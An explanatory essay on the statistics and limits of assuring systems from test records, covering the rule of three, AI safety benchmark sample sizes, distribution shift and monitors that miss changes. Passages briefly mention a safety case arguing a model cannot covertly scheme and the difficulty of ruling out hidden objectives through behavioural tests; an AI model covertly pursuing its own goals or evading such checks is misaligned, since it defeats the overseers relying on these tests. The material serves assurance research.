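# Effects-based assurance and its limits in unseen conditions

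## What effects-based assurance is and what it takes for granted

Effects-based assurance is the practice of vouching for a system based on how it behaved in tests, trials, or early use. A regulator relies on it when licensing a driverless car because of its crash record, as does a company that releases a language model because the model passed a set of safety tests. The practice is old and works well for many purposes, but it becomes less reliable when the conditions of use differ from those of the test.

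In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reserve the word "assurance" for justifying a claim that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only at a stated, very low rate, such as once in a million demands (a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act). Much work makes AI systems more reliable, but it is not assurance in this sense unless someone also gives reasons to believe that failures will stay below a stated rate.

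### Two kinds of evidence

Those reasons can come from effects evidence, meaning observations of what the system did, or from design-property evidence, which concerns how the system was built and what causes its behaviour. Design-property evidence includes the system's architecture, proofs about it, analysis of its internals, its training data and its development process.

Suppose an engineer has to decide whether an old road bridge can carry heavier lorries. She can do a load test, parking loaded lorries on the deck and measuring how far it bends, which gives her effects evidence. She can also use the dimensions of the beams and the strength of the steel to calculate the stress in each part, which gives her design-property evidence. The load test reflects the bridge's actual condition, including a rusted joint that the drawings omit, while the calculation can cover loads and positions that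 nobody tried. Bridge engineers use both. *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* presents load tests as a useful alternative where calculation gives no satisfactory answer. In one common procedure, engineers adjust the calculation until it matches the measured bending, then use the corrected calculation to find the maximum load.

Machine learning has the same division. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) distinguishes testing a trained model on data not used to train it, which is effects evidence, from proving mathematically that the model has a stated property, which is design-property evidence.

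"Effects-based assurance" is a description, not a standard engineering term. The nearest current label is probably "behavioural assurance", which Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply to AI evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Software engineers call testing "statistical" or "operational" when they choose tests to mirror real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes this as established practice for conventional software but still at an early stage for machine learning. In military use, "effects-based" refers to measuring what deliberate actions achieve, as in Bullock's US Air Force doctoral thesis (2006). Some engineers use different categories. MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, puts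 test and analysis in one class, between bare assertion and a full structured argument.

### From a test record to a claim about safety

The reasoning goes from observed outcomes to a failure rate in the test conditions, then to a failure rate in use, and finally to a claim about safety. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out much the same chain as far as the failure rate and notes that "Each link is conditional." A small test by Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, illustrates the conditions. They tested a program in which a language model reads a European Chemicals Agency page about a substance and returns the substance's official hazard statements. They gave three models the pages for nine substances, ten times each.

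One of the models, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, failed on 7 of its 87 usable runs. Counting failures requires a rule for telling failure from success, which engineers call an oracle, and the premise at this stage is that the oracle is correct. The rule here was strict and easy to apply because the answer had to match the agency's record exactly. A chatbot's advice is much harder to judge. Zhao points out that human raters disagree with one another and that language models acting as judges can favour longer answers or their own answers.

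Seven failures in 87 runs give a failure rate of about 8% in the test conditions if the runs were independent samples of those conditions. They were not quite independent. All seven failures came from a single substance, so another choice of nine substances might have produced none, or many more. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge this and put the effective number of tests, across all three models, between 9 and 267. Estimating a failure rate from a record in which the failure of interest never occurred also requires independent samples of the test conditions, as well as different statistical methods.

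To get from the test to real use, an assessor needs the linking assumption, the premise that connects behaviour in test conditions to behaviour in use. Part of it concerns frequencies. An operational profile is a statement of how often each kind of situation occurs in use, and with one in hand the arithmetic is simple:

failure rate in use = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₖθₖ

Here each p is the share of one kind of situation in use, and each θ is the system's failure rate on that kind. Gemini never failed on substances with a single hazard statement (18 runs) and failed about 10% of the time on substances with several (69 runs). For their example, Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that four in five substances would carry several statements, though nobody had measured the true mix. The raw counts then give an overall failure rate of 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. A user with the opposite mix would see about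 2% from the same model.

The formula also assumes that each θ stays constant, which is the more demanding assumption. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) observe in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that testers gather evidence from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures, and that each of these has to correspond to operational reality. An AI agent that keeps a memory between sessions can come to differ from the tested version even if nobody modifies it, because a week of work changes what it remembers. The kinds of situation also have to be defined narrowly enough. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt layouts with the same meaning. An assessor who treats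 all those layouts as one kind of situation and tests only one of them may get a θ that holds for few users.

Many test suites are meant to find faults rather than estimate a failure rate, so their designers pick hard and suspicious cases. Zhao places most challenging AI benchmarks closer to this approach than to testing that simulates ordinary use. In a study of nine large IBM software products, Adams found that about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. By Zhao's arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A count of faults is therefore a poor guide to a failure rate, unless the assessor corrects for how often each test case would come up in use.

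The last step is from a failure rate to a claim about safety. It assumes that the failures on the list include the harmful ones, and that the rate is low enough for harm of that severity. Reliability and safety are different properties, since a system may fail often without doing harm, or rarely but disastrously. In the chemistry case, all of Gemini's failures were empty answers, whereas every failure of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, left out one hazard statement. A chemist would probably notice an empty answer but could easily overlook one missing warning. A failure rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, so somebody has to analyse the hazards to work out the consequences.

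Engineers set out premises like these in an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim about a system, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) uses the definition from the engineers' community standard, which ties the argument to "a defined application in a defined environment". If the environment changes, the case therefore has to be re-examined, even if every test result still holds. The argument is also the part most likely to be missing. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case claiming that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own goals. Its researchers had divided one ingredient of scheming, a model's awareness of its own situation, into three abilities: knowing facts about language models, using those facts, and seeking new information. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability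 Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case contained no argument that the tests covered all three.

### How conditions can differ

The environment in such a definition is usually an operating domain, which engineers call an operational design domain (ODD). It consists of the conditions in which a system's makers mean it to work, such as types of road, weather and speeds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which lies outside the domain of a self-driving car developed for the European market. Nobody can assume that the car's safety guarantees hold outside that domain.

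An operating domain is the boundary around the conditions in which a system may operate, while an operational profile describes how often each condition occurs within that boundary. Two taxi services might both permit driving in heavy rain, but one might encounter it ten times as often. A situation can also fall inside the boundary without ever having been tested. Hodge and colleagues mention a European sign so rare that it appears in only a few training images, so the car may never have learned to handle it, although it is supposed to. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) applies to software the old statistical principle that testers must first describe the whole population of uses, both common and exceptional.

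A distribution shift is a difference between the situations sampled in testing and those that arise in use, or a difference in the right responses to them. In the usual notation, x is the situation, y is the right response, and p gives their probabilities.

| What changes | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How often situations occur: p(x) | Covariate shift | A car with mostly dry test miles goes to work in a rainy city. |
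| How often each answer is the right one: p(y) | Label shift | In flu season more patients have flu, though its symptoms are the same as ever. |
| The relation between situation and right answer: p(y given x) | Concept shift | Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, and the same symptoms now call for a different one. |
| Whether tests sampled the situation at all | Support mismatch | A face detector does well on benchmarks and fails on close-ups, which were absent from its training images. |

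Real changes often combine these. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads whose owner imports it to Britain. There it will encounter more rain than in much of America, unfamiliar road signs, and a keep-left rule that reverses the correct action in many ordinary situations.

The kinds of shift differ in how much of the old test record remains usable. If only the frequencies of situations have changed, and the assessor knows the new ones, the record can be reweighted. For example, if rain made up 5% of the test miles but makes up 40% of the miles in use, each rainy test mile counts eight times. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, describes this correction and a related one for label shift. Concept shift is harder to correct. The chapter gives the example of a world in which everyone starts calling cats dogs and dogs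 cats. The incoming photographs look exactly as before, so no one could detect the change from the inputs alone, and the remedy is to collect new labels.

Reweighting fails for situations that the tests never sampled, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, state that the relation between situation and right answer is arbitrary where there are no old data, so it cannot be estimated from those data. They instead compare each new situation with sampled ones nearby. To bound a model's error this way, they have to assume a limit on how fast its output can change between neighbouring situations. An assessor who has only counted the model's failures has not established that limit.

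### Why people rely on it anyway

Effects evidence rests on many premises, but an assessor can gather it without access to the system's internals, which is a great practical advantage. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments on AI and found that, under current law, independent evaluators can observe a model's behaviour and little else. More access would not always help. Richard and colleagues note that even the developers of the most advanced models cannot interpret the internal mechanisms, so they too rely mainly on observing how the models respond to chosen inputs. Seth and Sankarapu think such evidence is often adequate for bounded claims, for instance about demographic bias or robustness to specified disturbances, but they object to using it to show that a model has no hidden objectives.

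It also lets people compare systems that work in completely different ways. Tunctürk and colleagues gave the same nine pages to models from three companies and counted 0, 7 and 30 failures, without knowing how any of the models worked. Self-driving cars can even be compared with human drivers, because both have driving records, although nobody has a design analysis of a human driver. Bloomfield and Rushby begin their discussion of targets for self-driving cars with the American rate of fatal accidents, which is a little over 10 per billion miles.

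Analysis can also miss faults, because the analyst's list of hazards or assumptions about the environment may be wrong. The textbook chapter describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to look for that texture. Bloomfield and Rushby add that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that each work as specified, so checking the components one by one would not reveal them. One of their examples is MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX.

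Civil aviation has made this kind of discovery routine, even though its regulators never certify an aircraft on tests alone. Airlines report incidents promptly, investigators look for the cause, and the US aviation regulator can order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults in this way makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect.

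## What a failure-free test record shows when conditions stay the same

A failure-free record is a run of tests or use in which the failure of interest never occurred. It is most informative when the mix of situations in use exactly matches the mix in testing, the system never changes, the trials are independent, and the oracle never records a failure as a success. Even then, it supports only a limited claim about how rare the failure is.

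### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of failure on each trial. The chance of getting through one trial cleanly is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. An assessor can therefore ask how large p would have to be for the clean run to count as a surprise. By convention, a surprise is something with a chance of 5% or less:

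(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983, n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% for a hundred trials and 0.3% for a thousand. The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, a test would produce no failures at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system's rate is below 3/n, because calculating that probability requires a belief, formed before the test, about the rate.

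*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing the same for reported injuries, which are more common, would take that fleet 3.9 million miles without one, or about two months.

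These distances are minimums, because they assume a perfect record. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would fail the test 95% of the time. Even a fleet twice as safe would fail about 78% of the time. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, and 215 billion miles if its rate were only 5% lower.

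Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. That nearly equals RAND's distance, but RAND's distance settles the question of deaths only if there were none. The record supports much stronger conclusions about injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's own estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If those 841 crashes are an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Critics can dispute whether the comparison is fair, but luck is not a plausible explanation for a gap of that size.

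### Failure rates too low to show by testing

Aircraft must meet a much stricter target. American rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which works out to about one failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Each aircraft carries many systems that must meet this target, and even one system failing at this rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to an estimate cited by Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

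Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should expect of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Since the observer doesn't know λ, they averaged this chance over all possible rates, giving more weight to rates that make the clean record likely. For an observer who initially has no preference among rates, the answer is

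chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after n hours without failure, the observer should give even odds on n more. The chance of lasting another n/10 hours is 91% and the chance of lasting another 10n hours is 9%, which means a failure-free record supports confident predictions only over periods much shorter than the record.

The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours, about 115,000 years of testing, before expecting an even chance of another billion. Bloomfield and Rushby note that testing 1,000 copies at once would still take well over a century. The rule of three requires three times as much testing because it uses 95% confidence, a stricter standard than even odds.

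Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic for an engineer to start with no preference among failure rates, so they tried other starting beliefs. In one example, the program needed a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it had been tested for a thousand hours without failing. The observer could reach 50% only by starting at 46%, so the test added just four points. The gain depends on the shape of the starting belief, and is larger for someone who thinks the program will either fail early or hardly ever fail. Well-founded prior confidence can greatly reduce the testing needed, but it has to come from something other than the test.

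Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached the same conclusion at NASA and examined the ways engineers had hoped to avoid it. One was to keep repairing faults and extrapolate the improvement. In the data they used, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach an aircraft-grade target, and just finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found that improvement also slowed in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total time on test grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

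Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs, but nobody can establish independence at such low rates. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence predicts. A likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

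Faster testing can work only for some systems. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second needs about 1.1 million years of testing for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that handles one input a day would need only 16 months for the same target if each test took a tenth of a second. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that a person or program must also check every output. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but elsewhere describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate that way.

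### Clean results on AI safety benchmarks

A language model can answer thousands of test prompts in an afternoon, so testing should reveal more about it than about a flight controller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much can be concluded when a model answers a set of harmful requests without giving a harmful reply. According to Kaur, this result supports a claim about the model in use only if the sample is large enough to distinguish a real difference from noise, the prompts represent those the model will receive, and passing reflects a general tendency to avoid harm rather than a habit of refusing particular wordings.

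Kaur's calculations mostly concern sample size. They compare a risky model, which gives harmful replies at rate p, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. The value of a clean result is its likelihood ratio, the probability of that result from the risky model divided by its probability from the acceptable one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

If the ratio is 1, a clean result is equally likely either way and should not change anyone's mind. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly a clean result favours the acceptable model.

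AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the risky model gives harmful replies 1% of the time, a run with no failures is about 14 times as likely from the acceptable model, and the risky model has about a 0.5% chance of passing. If it gives them 0.1% of the time, a run with no failures is only 1.3 times as likely from the acceptable model, and the risky model has a 59% chance of passing.

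Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. For common harms, a clean result is strong evidence, and the benchmark doesn't have to be huge. If a model causes harm on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, and seven of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit are at least that large. A harm ten times rarer requires about ten times as many prompts.

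| What a clean result should achieve | Prompts needed at 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds twofold towards "acceptable" | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of wrongly passing below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

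Kaur claims that if a risky model gives harmful replies 1% of the time, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful reply. At that rate, both results favour the acceptable model, as Kaur's formula implies, because a risky model should give about five harmful replies in 520. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean record can outweigh a proven failure. At a rate of 0.1%, a single harmful reply does count against the model, and it carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

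Reversing the calculation gives the harm rate below which no benchmark of practical size would be informative enough. Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000 independent prompts and requires only a twofold shift in the odds, which puts the boundary at about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, even a test with no failures would not shift the odds twofold, although it would still put an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on the harm rate. The boundary depends on the number of prompts and the required shift. A regulator who starts from even odds, and who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a hundredfold shift, which raises the boundary to about 1 in 11,000.

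Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm falls below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of how often models produce such harms. The harm rates in the calculations are assumed, so the calculations show only how much a test of a given size could establish at a given rate.

All these figures treat each prompt as an independent trial, but people who build benchmarks often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry about the same information:

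effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With groups of 10 and a ρ of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent prompts. With groups of 25 and the same ρ, they would count as about 153, and the rule-of-three bound would rise from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the grouping for exact bounds. If ρ is 1, each group counts as one trial, so the hazard-statement test by Tunctürk and colleagues might have amounted to nine trials, one per substance.

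Published results often omit the information needed to correct for grouping. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, stated that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report didn't state how many were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes elicit harm, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total, and none with the information needed for the correction.

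### What more testing can cure

More independent trials reduce the role of luck, and the amount of testing needed is predictable. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier argument and objected to readers who had taken from it a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on how much failure-free operation an assessor can feasibly observe, and cheap computing had since made very long simulated tests possible.

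Improving a test can take less effort than running more tests. Kaur considers a red-team campaign in which experts adapt each attempt to the model's last reply. Suppose, for illustration, that such a campaign would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would be very weak evidence of safety. To estimate the 90% figure, a laboratory has to run the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each attempt depends on those before it.

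Running more trials doesn't correct an error that every trial shares. Littlewood and Strigini observed that as simulated testing became cheaper, doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, became more important than doubts about the number of tests. If an automated judge misses half of all harmful replies at random, the upper bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and doubling the number of prompts makes up for it. But if the judge never recognises one kind of harm, the record will show no failures of that kind however many prompts are run.

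Without a linking assumption, a failure-free result on a benchmark puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use, however many prompts the benchmark contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 opening messages that real users had sent to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the users' messages. This is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes, and these measures compare wording, not the risk of harm. The benchmarks might still resemble what malicious users type, but Kaur could not check because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

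## How a change in conditions breaks the inference

Suppose a hospital tests a robot that carries medicines between wards. The robot makes 3,000 trips without a collision, so by the rule of three its collision rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But nobody knows that the robot sees glass poorly and drives into half of the closed glass doors it meets. At the test hospital, it meets one on only 0.1% of trips. A second hospital then buys the robot, and there it meets one on 10% of trips.

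On each test trip, the robot had a 0.1% chance of meeting a closed glass door and a 50% chance of hitting it if it did, so the chance of a collision was 0.05%. It would have met such a door on only about three of the 3,000 trips. The chance of completing them all without a collision was (1 − 0.0005)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%, so the clean record was unsurprising. In the second hospital, the robot meets a closed glass door on 10% of trips, so its collision rate is 5%, which is fifty times the bound.

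The statistics were correct. The true rate in the test hospital was 0.05%, well below the bound, but the bound applied only to that hospital's mix of situations. Let Q be the mix in testing and P the mix in use. The failure rate in use is still the sum of pθ over all situations, each one's share of use times its failure rate. The tests measured a different sum, with each situation's share of the tests, q, in place of p:

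failure rate under Q = q₁θ₁ + q₂θ₂ + … + qₖθₖ

A clean record limits only the sum under Q. A situation with a tiny q can have a very large θ without adding much to that sum. How much it adds under P depends on how often it occurs there, which the tests didn't measure.

If q is zero, θ has no effect on the test record. A robot that hit every closed glass door would have a perfect record in a hospital with no glass doors, whether it made 3,000 trips or 3 million, but it would fail on every trip in a building where every route passed through one. Without a linking assumption, a clean record therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 100% in use.

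### What a bound for the new conditions costs

One such assumption has two parts: each θ is the same in testing and in use, and no situation is more than W times as frequent in use as in testing. Every pθ is then at most W times the matching qθ, so

failure rate in use ≤ W × failure rate in testing ≤ 3W/n

with the same 95% confidence as before. Statisticians call the ratio p/q the density ratio. For the glass doors it is 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 10%, which does cover the true rate of 5%.

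For a situation that the tests never sampled, W is infinite and the formula gives no bound. An assessor can still bound the risk if they know that the situation is rare in use. For example, if closed glass doors come up on at most 10% of trips, they can't cause collisions on more than 10% of trips. But the 10% figure describes the second hospital, so testing in the first can't establish it.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) works out this correction for the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the one at Britain's Sizewell B power station to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The safety standard IEC 61508 requires the tests behind such a claim to have the same distribution as the demands in operation. When they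 don't, the paper shows, n tests count as only n/W. The robot's 3,000 trips count as only 30 that match the second hospital's mix: the three past glass doors and 27 of the others.

Restoring the 0.1% bound by repeating the original test would take 300,000 trips. Testing the glass doors directly would take only about 300 trips past closed ones, instead of the original three, if the robot had no failures. Those trips would almost certainly expose the fault, since the robot has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past ten closed doors in a row.

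That many extra tests are enough if the assessor knows which situation will become more common. An assessor who knows only that some situation might become up to 10 percentage points more common has to add 300 tests for every situation on the list. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, which has five classes of demand, this adds 1,500 tests to the original 3,000. With a thousand classes, it would add 300,000.

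The list must also include closed glass doors. Suppose the assessor sorts trips only by length and time of day, and the two hospitals have the same mix of both. W then appears to be 1, but the collision rate on short daytime trips might be 0.05% in one hospital and 5% in the other. Because the records omit the doors, a change in frequencies looks like a change in θ, and the first part of the linking assumption fails.

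Such omissions are common in some fields. In tabular data, such as census records, the relation between inputs and right answers often changes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders. In computer vision, it is common for only the inputs to change, because people label images consistently.

### Which terms an assessor can measure before deployment

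A well-known result in machine learning gives a bound without any list of situations. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier trained in one setting and used in another. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they proved that

error in use ≤ error in testing + ½d + λ

Engineers measure the error in testing on ordinary labelled test data. The divergence, d, measures how well classifiers of the relevant kind can tell inputs in the two settings apart. Engineers estimate d by mixing inputs from both settings and training another classifier to identify which setting each came from. If this classifier does no better than chance, d is close to 0. If it is always right, d is 2 and the bound is useless, because ½d alone allows an error rate of 100%.

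Estimating d requires no labels, so it is sometimes possible before deployment. The second hospital could film its corridors before the robot arrived. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how representative the footage was, and a week of filming in summer might miss doors that staff close in winter.

The remaining term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the two settings that any single rule of the kind under consideration could achieve. It is small if one rule works well in both settings. Measuring it requires the right answers for inputs from the new setting, which an assessor normally lacks before deployment. Suppose a red line on the floor marks the robots' lane in one hospital and a closed area in the other. The footage could look identical, making d zero, while λ would be large because no single rule for red lines suits both hospitals. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some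 rule does well in both settings, and their bound is useful only to the extent that this is true.

A better algorithm can't remove the need for such assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are closely spaced points on a line, and every second point appears in testing while the rest appear in use. The right answer is 0 at every test point and 1 at every point in use. The right answer at each point never changes, so the relation between situation and answer is constant in the technical sense. But a rule that splits the line at a threshold can barely separate the two sets of points, so one with a perfect test score is wrong almost everywhere in use.

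The constant relation doesn't help there because no point occurs in both settings. Giving each missing point a tiny share of the tests would hardly change the result, since W would be finite but enormous. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that an algorithm without labelled examples from use needs both similar inputs and a rule that works in both settings, even if the relation is constant.

Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't solve the problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return several plausible answers when they are unsure, as a medical triage system might. The returned set must contain the right answer at a stated rate for every class, including rare ones. A classifier can always meet this requirement by returning every possible answer, but then it is useless.

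One proof uses two possible worlds with the same labelled test data and the same inputs in use, but different right answers for some of those inputs. A method without labels from use has the same data in both worlds, so to be reliable in both it has to return needlessly large sets of possible answers in one of them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) contains a similar proof about systems that flag unfamiliar inputs, showing that a drift among familiar inputs can look exactly like the arrival of unfamiliar ones.

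Han and colleagues leave open the possibility that unlabelled data is sometimes adequate. If the assessor can justify assuming covariate shift, label shift or a limit on the density ratio, fewer worlds remain possible and a guarantee may be available. Without such an assumption, someone has to label examples from the new setting. The number of examples required grows slightly faster than the number of classes, and it quadruples when the permitted error in the thresholds is halved.

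### What reweighting can correct

Reweighting counts each test p/q times, so in the second hospital's mix each of the robot's three trips past a glass door would count a hundred times. But the robot didn't collide with anything on those trips, so the reweighted collision rate would still be zero. Reweighting changes how much each result counts without adding any evidence about glass doors. It works well only if the tests include many examples of every situation that matters in use.

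Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured how well effects-based assurance works under controlled changes in conditions. They used classifiers that identify what a user is asking a virtual assistant to do and answer only when they seem likely to be right. A classifier's coverage is the share of requests it answers, and its precision is the share of those answers that are right. Their default target was 90% precision, certified from labelled data.

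One experiment raised the share of requests outside the assistant's scope from about 6% in the original pool to 30%, which is a label shift. Another left the requests unchanged but turned some confident, correct answers into errors, a concept shift that the paper calls conditional.

| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old thresholds | 75.3% | Not stated |
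| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with the exact frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional shift | Recalibrate with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional shift | Recalibrate with new labels | Nothing certified | None |

Reweighting with the exact label frequencies corrected for the label shift, but the classifiers then answered fewer than half of all requests. Engineers rarely know these frequencies exactly. When Priye and colleagues estimated them, the classifiers answered more requests but missed the precision target. An assessor who relies on reweighting therefore has to justify the frequencies used.

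Reweighting could not correct for the conditional shift because the requests were as frequent as before, so every density ratio was 1. New labels from the changed conditions restored precision at the 5% level but cut coverage by about half. At the 10% level, no run produced a certificate, and the classifiers abstained on every request.

The experiment also included a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and raised an alarm when the results changed. It detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A shift that small adds at most two or three errors per hundred labelled answers, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Users receive the wrong answers until the shift is detected.

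A monitor that uses no labels can miss almost all changes that affect the right answers but not the inputs. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built one for models that make predictions from tables of data, and it detected many harmful changes in the inputs. Its fixed settings limit false alarms to about 7% of batches when the inputs come from the same distribution as before. If only the right answers change, the input distribution stays the same, so the monitor still raises an alarm on no more than about 7% of batches, however far accuracy falls.

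Reweighting can also make a classifier worse. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that an engineer can't distinguish using only the available data. Training on reweighted data greatly improves the classifier for one task and badly damages it for the other, so the engineer can't know which result to expect.

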